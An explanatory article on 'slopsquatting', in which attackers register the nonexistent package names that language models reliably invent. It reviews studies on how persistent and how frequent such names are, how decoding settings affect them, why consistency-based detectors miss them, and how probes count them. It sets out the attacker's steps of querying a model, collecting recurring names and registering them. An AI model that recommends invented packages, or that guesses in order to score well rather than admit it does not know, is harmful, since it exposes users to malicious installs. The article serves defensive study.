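# Probing a Language Model for the False Names It Reliably Invents

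## Invented names and why someone might collect them

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and most programming assistants, sometimes name software packages, scientific papers, functions or web addresses that do not exist. The names usually look right, and some recur when someone repeats the question. Security researchers care about this because several naming systems let anyone claim an unused name. An attacker who knows which nonexistent package a model tends to recommend can publish something under that name and wait for users to install it. A defender with the same knowledge can block the name or repair the model. Both need a list of these names, which they get with a probe, a set of prompts together with a method for extracting the names in the model's answers and checking whether they exist.

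The idea developed around software packages, which show most clearly how a wrong answer can become a security problem.

### How a model comes to name a package that does not exist

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on patterns the model learned in training from a very large body of writing and code, and no step looks up package names in a catalogue.

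A model usually gets a popular package's name right because the training text contains it thousands of times, which makes the correct sequence of tokens by far the most probable. For an obscure task, the most probable sequence may be an invented name that follows the naming habits of the field. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, long offered a command called "huggingface-cli", but the package that supplies it is "huggingface_hub". Models' installation instructions used the command's name, though no package had that name until a researcher registered an empty one to see who would download it.

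One setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. If a token has the score z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that at T = 1 three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At T = 0.5 the same scores give about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at T = 2 about 47, 33 and 19. Near zero the model picks the top candidate practically every time. So a low temperature makes answers more uniform, but it does not make them more true: if the top candidates spell out a nonexistent package, that package will turn up in nearly every answer. A high temperature adds errors of its own. Gooding (2025), in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, summarises the tests of 16 models that Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues describe in *Package Hallucinations* (2025). The models invented more names as the temperature rose, and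 at high settings some of them gave more invented package names than real ones. (Gooding writes for Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages.)

Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning model outputs that state something false or nonexistent as if it were fact. An invented name is a narrower kind of hallucination, an identifier for something that did not exist when the model produced the name. The definition specifies the time because an invented name can later become real. Once somebody registers "huggingface-cli", the same recommendation points to a real package, and anyone who checks only whether the name exists will find nothing wrong.

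The early guess that models were remembering packages that had since disappeared explains few of the invented names. By Gooding's account, only 0.17 percent of the invented names in the 16-model study matched packages that PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, had removed between 2020 and 2022. The check did not cover removals in other years. Confusion between languages explains more, since 8.7 percent of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

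### What an install command does

Programmers get most of their packages, which are reusable pieces of code, from a registry, a public catalogue of software that can be installed by name. Python has PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript has npm. When a programmer types an install command and a name, the installer requests exactly that name from the registry, downloads a current version along with any other packages it needs, and puts the files where programs can load them. If the registry has no package with that name, the installer stops with an error.

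The installation error for an invented name protects the user only until somebody publishes a package under that name. The installer can confirm that the package exists, but not that it is the one the user or the model intended.

Anyone with an account can publish, and a free name goes to whoever takes it first. No person reads a first upload before it goes public, and it is hard to see how anyone could, given the volume. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects that year. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports 8,000 to 24,000 a month in 2026, and only one full-time safety engineer and a handful of volunteers. PyPI automatically flags names that look like misspellings of existing ones and has lately begun to reject malformed files, overlong version numbers and disposable e-mail addresses, but these checks have little to do with what the code does. According to npm's *Threats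 and Mitigations*, npm scans packages for known malicious content and runs them to look for suspicious behaviour. But npm conceded in 2017 that it could not determine at publication whether a package was malicious, because the question is equivalent to the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for every program.

Much therefore depends on removing malicious packages after they are published. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspect project so that users cannot easily install it, and in 2025 they dealt with 66 percent of malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day. Those times are counted from when somebody files a report, so a package that nobody has noticed can stay up much longer.

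For years, npm packages could include scripts that ran automatically during installation. GitHub, which owns npm, explains that attackers liked these scripts, which let them attack without waiting for a program to use the package. Since July 2026, under the new defaults described in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), such scripts run only if the user has explicitly allowed them. A malicious package can still act later, when a program loads it.

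### Typing errors, private names and invented names

Attackers exploited wrong names long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, they register a likely misspelling of a popular package's name and wait for people to type it by mistake. On July 19, 2017, an npm user published a batch of packages with names similar to well-known ones, including "crossenv", which imitated the popular "cross-env". It collected users' environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. Nobody alerted npm until August 1. By then "crossenv" had 679 downloads, but npm estimated that at most 50 were real installations. Mirrors that copy the whole registry account for 30 to 40 downloads of each version of a package, and "crossenv" had 16 versions. Download counts can therefore overstate the number of victims.

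In dependency confusion, the developer requests the correct name but gets an attacker's package. Companies and large projects often keep their own packages in a private or separate index, and an attacker who learns one of those names registers it in the public registry. If the installer gives the public copy priority, it fetches the attacker's package. This happened in December 2022 to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch shipped the package "torchtriton" from its own index, and somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Because the installer gave PyPI priority, users of PyTorch's nightly test versions got the malicious one.

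Slopsquatting is registering a package under a name that language models invent. The user types the name correctly and the installer looks in the right place, but the model's advice was wrong. Filters against typosquatting are of limited use because they look for near-copies of real names, and by Gooding's account only 13 percent of the invented names in the 16-model study were a single character away from a real package. The security company Aikido makes the same point about npm's protection, saying that most invented names don't resemble any package there.

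The attacks also differ in how the attacker finds a name worth taking. A typosquatter can work from a list of popular packages. For dependency confusion, the attacker has to search open-source repositories, inspect shipped software or guess, according to SLSA (2024), a project that writes standards for software supply chains. A slopsquatter only has to question a model, and can automate the questioning.

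Andrew Nesbitt, who created Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, suggests that some invented names will match real private ones, because training data includes leaked company code. An attacker who registered invented names in bulk might then hit companies' internal packages without researching the companies first. Nesbitt calls this speculative and knows of no case.

### The tests of 2023 and 2024, and the word for it

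Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, described the attack in June 2023 in *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?* Lanyado (2023) took popular how-to questions on more than 40 subjects from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A script put them to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and asked for more packages after each answer. It then extracted the package names from the install commands and looked them up in the registries. At least one unpublished package appeared in the answers to more than 40 of the 201 questions about Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and more than 80 of the 227 questions about Python.

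Those figures add up to 428 questions and a share of at least 28 percent. Nine months later, Lanyado described the test as having 457 questions and a share of "almost 30%", the numbers usually cited. The difference of 29 questions has no stated explanation, but it hardly changes the result. It matters more that the percentage is a share of questions, not of package names. The follow-up request also pushed the model past its obvious suggestions, so a programmer who asked once and took the first answer would probably have seen fewer invented names.

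Lanyado also acted out the whole attack. He found an npm package name that the model had invented, published a harmless package under it, asked a similar question in a new conversation, got the same name and installed the package. This shows that each step can lead to the next, but he played both attacker and victim, with one model and one chosen name, so it remains unclear how often a stranger would get the same name.

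Lanyado repeated the test in March 2024, after moving to Lasso Security. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports 2,500 questions on over 100 subjects, covering five languages (Python, Node.js, Go, .NET and Ruby) and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Cohere's Coral). This time the prompt told the models to admit when they did not know, but they still often invented packages, at rates from 22 percent for GPT-3.5 to 65 percent for Gemini. The post also gives a count of 47,803 for the "how to" questions alone, which conflicts with the total of 2,500. The percentages seem to be based on the larger number, since Lanyado told Dark Reading for *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface* that the models averaged 35 percent over almost 48,000 questions, and 35 is the simple average of the four published rates. All four models have long been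 superseded, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Lanyado called the technique "AI package hallucination". The word "slopsquatting" came two years later, and sources differ on whom to credit. TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*, for instance, names only Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation. Nesbitt says that he and Larson were talking in April 2025 about registries' logs of failed requests, which record every nonexistent package that somebody tried to install. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. The dates of other sources fit this account. Gooding's article of April 8 credits Larson with the word and Nesbitt with spreading it, and four days later the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the post, which thanks Larson and describes slopsquatting as "The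 AI brother of typosquatting."

The conversation also covered collecting invented names from logs of failed requests. Such a log is a better list than any probe can produce, because it contains only names that somebody has already acted on. Nesbitt has since heard these logs described as "toxic waste". A registry could use them to spot slopsquatting, but an attacker could use them to choose which names to register. Outsiders have no access to the logs, so an attacker normally has to question a model and infer which names other people will see.

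### The attacker's reasoning

That inference rests on five premises. The attack needs all of them, and each will be tested in turn.

1. Some errors repeat. If a model invented a different name every time, a list of past inventions would tell the attacker nothing about future ones.
2. A probe can find the errors that repeat. The attacker does not see other people's conversations and has to guess what they ask. Lanyado guessed from Stack Overflow, which is reasonable but covers only questions that many people had already asked in public.
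3. Other users get the same errors. They word their questions differently, use other models and settings, and may be deep in a long conversation when the package comes up.
4. The name can be claimed. It has to be registrable, that is, open to any outsider under the rules of the registry or naming system. Many of the names in Lanyado's 2024 test were not. Go has no central registry, and its packages live at web addresses and in code repositories, so an invented Go name often pointed to a domain or user account that somebody already owned. The .NET registry reserves prefixes for companies such as Microsoft and Google.
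5. Someone acts on it. A person has to install the package, or an agent does, meaning a language model that can run commands and install software itself. Some of the package's code then has to run.

Suppose people ask a model n questions about some task in a month, a share q of the answers contain one particular invented name, and a share a of the people who see the name install it. An attacker who has registered the name can expect n × q × a installations. With made-up figures of 100,000 questions, 1% of answers and 5% of readers, that gives 1,000 mentions of the name and 50 installations. If those 1,000 mentions were spread over 1,000 different invented names, each name would bring an expected 0.05 installations, and the attacker would have to find and register all of them to reach 50. The total number of errors is the same in both cases, so an overall error rate, which is what studies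 most often report, cannot settle the first premise.

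## Errors that repeat and errors that do not

The first premise concerns single names, so it needs a measure for each name, not just for the whole model. A name's persistence can be measured by p, the probability that a particular prompt, given to a particular model at particular settings, produces that name. The same name can have a p of 0.9 for one question and 0.01 for another. In the estimate of installations above, q, the share of answers that contain the name, is the average of p over everything people ask about the task.

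### Ten reruns of a prompt that had failed

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), the full paper on the 16-model test, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models repeat an invented package name. They took four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B), drew 500 prompts at random from those that had already produced an invented Python package, and ran each prompt ten more times. The original name came back more than once in 58 percent of cases (all ten times in 43 percent and two to nine times in 15 percent), exactly once in 3 percent and never in 39 percent.

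If the runs are independent, a name returns in all ten with probability p¹⁰, which is 5 percent when p is 0.74. So for a name that returned in all ten runs, p is above about 0.74 with 95 percent confidence. The same calculation with 1 − p gives an upper limit of about 0.26 for a name that never returned. These limits are loose because ten runs are few. A name with a p of 0.1 has a 35 percent chance of not returning in any of the ten runs, yet one in ten people who ask that question would still get it.

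Still, the names clearly fall into very different groups. If they all had a p of 0.5, only 2 in 1,024 would score zero or ten, but 82 percent did in the experiment.

The study chose prompts that had already produced a false name once, which skews the sample toward persistent names. A name with a p of 0.9 is nine times as likely to appear in a first pass as a name with a p of 0.1. If the sample contained equal numbers of both, the rare names would outnumber the persistent ones nine to one among all the names the models could invent for these prompts. The 43 percent share of persistent names therefore doesn't apply to all the names a model can invent. The sample does suit the case of an attacker, who also finds names by seeing them once. The published shares imply that the original name came back in 46 to 57 percent of all reruns, so a name that has appeared once has roughly an even chance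 of appearing the next time someone enters the same prompt.

That holds for the experiment's settings, which may differ from those of ordinary use. In their main test, Spracklen and colleagues had the models write code at a temperature of 0.7, then asked for the package names at 0.01, once by showing the model its code and once by restating the original task. They do not say whether the reruns kept these settings. If they did, restating the task would produce nearly the same list every time, while the answers to the question about the code would vary with the code. That alone could produce one peak at ten and another at zero. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 picks an invented name over a real one 60 percent of the time. The chance of getting the invented name ten times in a row is then 0.6 percent, but at a temperature of 0.01 it is nearly 100 percent. Spracklen and colleagues put the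 usual default between 0.7 and 1, so their result may overstate how often an ordinary user would get the same name.

The models are also old by now, and the largest replication on newer ones did not repeat this part. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran nearly 40,000 prompts on each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, but ran each prompt only once per model, so p cannot be estimated. There is indirect evidence that names still recur. About 935 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers contained an invented name, but there were only 605 different names, so some must have come up under more than one question.

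Better evidence on how persistence changes as models improve comes from outside programming. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models science and trivia questions and drew 15 further answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. They call an error self-consistent if all 15 match the model's original wrong answer, which by the arithmetic above means a p of more than about 0.82. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. If package names behave the same way, the overall error rate could fall while the names that an attacker wants stay almost as common. None of these studies tested that for packages.

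### Why the likeliest word can be the wrong one

Spracklen and colleagues also varied the temperature. The two OpenAI models invented only slightly more names as it rose from 0 to 1, but the rate climbed steeply between 1 and 2, to 31.8 percent of all names for GPT-3.5 and 8.9 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. At such settings the model often draws low-probability tokens, and the resulting errors probably differ from one run to the next. So a high temperature probably makes each invented name less persistent, though the experiment measured only the rate of invented names.

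The opposite approach is to keep improbable tokens out. Spracklen and colleagues tried three filters. Top-p keeps only the likeliest tokens, up to a set total probability. Top-k keeps a fixed number of them, for instance the best ten. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the leader's. If invented names came from unlucky draws, the filters should have removed a good part of them. Instead the rate went up slightly, by 1.16 percent on average. (OpenAI's interface allowed only the top-p test, so the other two filters rest on CodeLlama and DeepSeek alone.)

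Filters of this kind do not remove an invented name made of likely tokens, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, can produce such a name more often. Suppose a package name can begin with token A, at 55 percent, or token B, at 45 percent. After B, the rest of a real name follows almost certainly. After A, the probability spreads over many endings, and the most likely one, at 40 percent, completes an invented name. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives the real name about 45 percent of the time and this invented name 22 percent of the time. Greedy decoding picks A and then the invented ending every time, which raises the persistence of the error from 0.22 to 1, even though the real name is the most likely complete name.

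Results from Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates, fit this picture. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 coding tasks to 14 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. The rate of invented crates varied little with the decoding settings or model size. A steady rate does not prove that the same names recur, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that random sampling causes most of the errors.

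### How far the names are from real ones

If invented names were misspellings, they would be close in spelling to real names. The usual measure of this is Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "crossenv" is one insertion away from "cross-env". "huggingface-cli" is three substitutions away from "huggingface_hub" if hyphens and underscores count as the same character, as they do on PyPI.

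Spracklen and colleagues measured the distance from 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real package:

| Edits to the nearest real package | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

A fifth of all the names were ten or more edits away from a real package. Gooding gives 13 percent as the share of names one character away, but that figure is from the first row, which also includes names two edits away.

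Spracklen and colleagues take the large distances as a sign that invented names are more random and harder to predict, but distance alone does not show this. A name that joins two real package names is many edits away from both, yet anyone who knows those two names could still guess it.

Short distances are also hard to interpret, because the registries are so crowded that almost any short string is close to some real name. Churilov counts about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. Of the 104 names that all five of the newer models invented, 81 are within two edits of a real name, which in Churilov's view "says little". Churilov therefore counts only the 54 names that are one edit away, which account for more than half of all mentions of the 104. That is far more than in the older data, so a filter against typosquatting might catch more of the names that several models share than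 the 13 percent suggests, though part of the difference must come from the growth of the registries.

Articles about slopsquatting often give a different breakdown. Aikido, for instance, credits the 16-model study with finding that 38 percent of invented names are conflations of two real things, 13 percent are variants with a typing error and 51 percent are pure fabrications. The main text of the paper contains no such classification, and the three shares add up to 102 percent. They appear to be a distorted version of the paper's edit distances. Gooding's summary had already described the 38 percent as names of moderate similarity, "suggesting overlap in naming structure", and the nearly half at six or more edits as "fully fabricated". The 51 percent does not match the 48.6 percent in the last row, but it does match the sum of the first two rows, which are the names most like real ones. If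 the number came from there, it has the wrong label. Spracklen and colleagues counted edits and did not sort names by origin, and they describe the underlying causes as an open question.

### Where the names come from

One cause is that a package can have one name for installing and another for use in code. In Python, for example, programmers install "Pillow" but write "import PIL". Training code is full of import lines, and a model that turns one into an install command may name a package that does not exist. The import line itself is correct, and the name in it counts as invented only when the model presents it as something to install. The "huggingface-cli" case was similar, but the name of a command replaced the package's name. These errors stem from thousands of correct lines of code, so it would not be surprising if they persisted. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that such mismatches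 caused most of the mistakes made by a checker for coding models that run on a user's own machine.

Models also apply naming conventions too broadly. Ember, a JavaScript framework, ships many modules inside its main package under names that look like those of separate packages, and all five models Churilov tested treated some of these modules as separate packages. Zheng and colleagues found a similar error in Rust, where models treated parts of the language's own standard library as external crates. Churilov suggests that several models may invent the same name because their shared training text refers to a package by an informal name, or because they overgeneralise conventions. Both explanations are plausible, but Churilov did not test either.

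Confusion between languages accounts for a limited share of the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7 percent of the invented Python names are real JavaScript packages, and that only 663 names, under 1 percent, appear in the catalogues of eight other languages. Some of the JavaScript matches may be coincidence, since npm had 5.1 million packages at the time, about nine times as many as PyPI, and a plausible name has a fair chance of matching one.

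Besides these particular routes to a wrong name, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect errors, even from a model whose training text contains none. The paper compares writing valid statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus two terms that are usually small. One is the number of valid statements divided by the number of wrong ones. The other measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from real frequencies. When both terms are small, a model that often sorts statements wrongly will also write false ones.

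Telling true statements from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn such a fact only if it appears in the training text. The number of facts that appear there exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of 100 draws from a population are things that appear only once in the sample, the chance that the next draw will be something new is about 20 percent. A model that names a date for a missing birthday will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

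Little-known packages, like rarely mentioned birthdays, seldom appear in the training text. All 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested invented more names for questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year, by about 10 percent on average. Such topics are less likely to appear in the training text often, or at all.

The argument about rare facts explains why errors occur but not why they repeat. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. An attacker could not exploit errors that scatter like this. For an error to persist, something must make one wrong answer much more likely than the others. Kalai and Vempala deliberately left this out of the proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), on which the newer work builds. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the basic version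 of the proof treats all statements missing from the training text as equally likely to be true. With package names, however, naming habits make some unseen names far more plausible than others, and import lines or careless tutorials may repeat a wrong name many times. Kalai and colleagues also list other sources of error that could have this effect, including falsehoods in the training text and models that represent a problem badly. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. The difference between scattered and concentrated errors would explain the two peaks in the rerun experiment, but the paper does not sort the names in a way that could confirm this.

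Another example suggests that missing knowledge is not the only cause of these errors. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B is asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather forecasting centre, and lists both real and nonexistent packages. The paper proposes that the model does not reliably distinguish valid names from names that merely sound valid in the context, which is close to the sorting problem described by Kalai and colleagues.

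A model unsure of a name could also decline to give one. Later training should encourage this, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual tests encourage guessing. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Developers choose between models partly by such scores.

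### Why asking again does not expose a persistent error

Once someone has registered an invented name, a lookup can no longer show that the model made it up, so a defender needs another sign that the answer is wrong. A common method is to ask the model the same question several times and distrust answers that keep changing.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They draw about ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same, judged by whether each implies the other. They compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ s ln s, where s is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers with ten different meanings give an entropy of 2.3, a split of five and five gives 0.69, and ten answers that agree give zero. A high entropy indicates a likely error. Across 30 combinations of models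 and question sets, the method did better than the alternatives Farquhar and colleagues tried.

But a correct answer that the model gives every time also has an entropy of zero. An invented package with a p of 0.95 will usually appear in nine or all ten answers, and nine out of ten gives an entropy of only 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on the random draw. They say that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

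Simpler versions have the same gap. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that draws two answers, has the model judge whether they agree, and declines to answer if they do not. On 4,326 factual questions, the filter reduced the number of both wrong and right answers. If the model judges agreement correctly, an invented name passes the filter with probability p², which is 1 percent when p is 0.1 and 90 percent when p is 0.95. The filter therefore removes nearly all the one-off names, which are of little use to an attacker, but keeps nearly all the persistent ones.

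Tan and colleagues measured this gap on science and trivia questions. They scored each detector by how reliably it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from answer to answer, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can score below chance because right answers sometimes vary a little, while self-consistent errors, by definition, never do. A model's confidence is not a safe guide either, as Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) note about models that write code in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*.

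Asking the model directly works somewhat better. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether names belonged to valid Python packages. Three were right more than 75 percent of the time, even about names they had invented, but CodeLlama called most names valid. The test mixed persistent names with one-off ones, so it does not show how accurate the models were on persistent names alone. Tan and colleagues found that asking a model whether its own answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on the others.

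Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to spot errors from a model's internal activations. Adding the activations of a different model given the same answer helped most, and it raised the classifier's scores on self-consistent errors in every comparison. They tried this because different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. A second model would help less in detecting a package name that both models invent.

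## How a probe is built and what can make it wrong

A model repeats its persistent errors when asked again, so a probe has to check the answers against something outside the model. Choices about what to ask, how to extract the names and how to look them up can each change the measured error rate by more than the differences between today's best models. The 16-model test by Spracklen and colleagues is the best worked example, because most later probes use parts of its design and several have revealed problems with it.

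### The questions

Spracklen and colleagues took half of their questions from Stack Overflow. They picked 240 subject tags with more than 5,000 questions each, then took the 20 top-voted questions under each tag from 2023 and the 20 top-voted from all earlier years. That gave 9,600 questions each for Python and JavaScript. For the other half, they collected the official descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm and had Llama 2 70B turn each description into a one-sentence request for code that does the same job. Sixteen models answered the Python questions, and 14 answered the JavaScript ones because two models were Python specialists. Each model answered 19,200 questions per language, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

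Both sources of questions are skewed. Some popular Stack Overflow questions need no code, but Spracklen and colleagues kept them and told the models to reply "None" in such cases. Zheng and colleagues filtered more strictly when they built Rust tasks from the comments in GitHub projects, discarding 218 of 1,011 as too vague or too closely tied to one project or platform. Questions written from package descriptions always describe a task that a real package does, and some name the package. One published example asks for code that imports Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. These questions leave out the requests programmers make for things that no package does.

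Neither half includes many people who arrive with a wrong name in mind. In *Names Can Hurt*, Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu wrote 300 Python requests by hand and made about 105 of them deliberately tempting, for example by asking about packages that do not exist. After one retry, their small Llama model still gave a suspect name on 73 percent of the most tempting group, but on none of the 20 data-engineering tasks. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Djire, Barr and colleagues report that rates rose by up to 45 percentage points when the question already contained a made-up name. They also summarise an earlier study, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) by Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, which covered Python, JavaScript and Rust and compared small models with large ones and coding models with general ones. Its rates depended on the language,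 the size of the model and how specific the request was. So a single error rate for "language models" doesn't mean much, and neither does a rate for one model unless the questions are reported with it.

### From answers to names

Spracklen and colleagues decided against reading package names off the import lines in code, because the name in an import line need not be the package's name. The package Pillow, for example, is imported as "PIL". PyPI enforces no relationship between the two names, and several packages may supply a module of the same name, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*. The guide warns against installing a package just because some code imports that name.

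They used three rules instead. The first picks out install commands that a model wrote without being asked. The second and third use the two follow-up questions about packages, one asked with the model's code and one with the original task.

Install commands appeared in 7 percent of the output and supplied about 55,000 of the 1.2 million Python names, or under 5 percent. The published rates therefore mostly describe what models produce when asked for a list of packages. That may be a harsher test than ordinary use. The instructions for the third rule required the answer to begin with a package name, so a model could not reply that the task needed no package. In 14 of the 16 Python tests, models invented names less often in install commands than overall, though the gap was tiny for OpenAI's models.

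Churilov reused the questions of Spracklen and colleagues but asked no follow-ups, and took names directly from the install commands and import lines in the answers. This is closer to what a user sees, but it misses packages listed elsewhere, such as in a requirements file, and every package after the first in a Python install command. By the published totals, Spracklen and colleagues got about 3.4 names per question from GPT-4 Turbo, while Churilov got about 0.7 per answer from the five newer models. A model that has to name three or four packages will probably include some it doesn't know well.

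Extraction can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Raj and Sahu's first extractor searched the whole answer and picked up words such as "python" and "github" from the prose, and abbreviations such as "np" from the code. With that version, 79 percent of their test prompts ended in failure. Better extraction reduced this to 57 percent, and a table of 24 known import names, together with a software update, reduced it to 30 percent. (The three sets of prompts overlapped but were not identical, so the comparison is approximate.) Those errors at least showed up as failures, but some extraction errors don't. In *Slopsquatting*, the developer Schipper (2026) searched a month of transcripts from coding agents for install commands, and the first version of the script mistook the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names. All three are registered package names, so looking them up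 did not reveal the mistake.

A name in the code does not always lead to an installation. In Rust, mentioning a crate in the source code does not download it. The programmer or an agent first has to add it to a separate file that lists the project's dependencies. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the wrong references they count as an early sign of trouble.

### What the 2024 figures count

In the last step, Spracklen and colleagues checked each name against fixed lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024, and counted every missing name as invented. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7 percent) were missing, and these included 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2 percent invented names, and the open models, which anyone can download, averaged 21.7 percent. Individual rates ranged from 3.59 percent for GPT-4 Turbo on Python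 to 35.7 percent for CodeLlama 7B on JavaScript.

The overall 19.7 percent is a share of all names pooled, so models that named more packages count for more. MagiCoder named about 256,000 packages and WizardCoder 33B about 60,000, so MagiCoder counts for about four times as much. The 5.2 and 21.7 percent are averages of test results, in which every test counts equally.

All of these are mention-level rates, the share of all names given by a model that are invented. A generation-level rate is the share of all answers that contain at least one invented name. *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing such errors, calls the first the package hallucination rate and the second the response hallucination rate. Djire and colleagues add a third, which takes the invented share within each answer and averages those shares over all answers. The three rates can differ widely. For example, a model might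 give ten answers, nine naming one real package each and one naming ten packages, five of them invented. The mention-level rate is then 5 out of 19, or 26 percent, the generation-level rate is 10 percent, and the average of the shares is 5 percent.

Studies can seem to disagree when one reports the share of names that were invented and another reports the share of questions that produced an invented name. Spracklen and colleagues report Python rates of 5.76 percent for GPT-3.5 and 4.05 percent for GPT-4, and write that their rates are four to six times lower than Lanyado's. But their rates are shares of names, and Lanyado's are shares of questions. GPT-3.5 gave Spracklen and colleagues about four Python names per question. If each name independently had a 5.76 percent chance of being invented, 21 percent of the questions would produce at least one invented name. Lanyado found 22 percent for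 the same model. The match is partly luck, since errors cluster in difficult questions and Lanyado also tested other languages, but most of the gap could come from the difference in units.

The generation-level rate is the more useful of the two to an attacker, because the number of people who see an invented name depends on how many answers contain one.

### The same questions in 2026

Between April 22 and 28, 2026, Churilov asked the five newer models the questions from the 2024 study and collected 199,840 answers, which cost about $1,160 in fees. The first three columns of figures are Churilov's, and the last divides the generation-level rate by the share of questions the model answered.

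| Model | Mention-level rate | Generation-level rate | Refusals | Generation-level rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest refusal rate and the lowest rate of invented packages, partly because an answer with no code cannot contain an invented package. Its 31.51 percent refusal rate may not reflect how it normally behaves, since Churilov counts empty answers and "none" as refusals and ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. With refusals left out, it ranks in the middle for invented packages. Even that comparison is not quite fair, because the questions a model declines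 are probably not a random sample. DeepSeek's results are uncertain for a different reason, which is that some of the responses carried the identifier of a newer model.

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, placing their range between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent and the commercial average of 5.2 percent. But the 3.59 percent is for Python alone. The conclusion still holds with GPT-4 Turbo's rate for both languages together, 3.76 percent, but the two languages changed in opposite directions. The newer models all did worse than GPT-4 Turbo on Python, with rates of 4.38 to 5.95 percent, and better on JavaScript, with 1.67 to 2.93 percent compared with its 4.00. It is hard to tell from these results whether the models changed or the extraction did.

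The kind of question that produces more invented names has also changed. In 2024 the Stack Overflow questions produced the higher rate in 29 of the 30 tests. In 2026 the questions written from package descriptions did so for all five models, with roughly 5 percent of names invented, against 2 to 3 percent for the Stack Overflow questions. Churilov suggests that artificial questions stray from what models saw in training, but that should have been true in 2024 too. The follow-up questions seem a likelier cause. Spracklen and colleagues asked for useful packages even when a Stack Overflow question needed none, whereas Churilov counted only the packages that an answer used.

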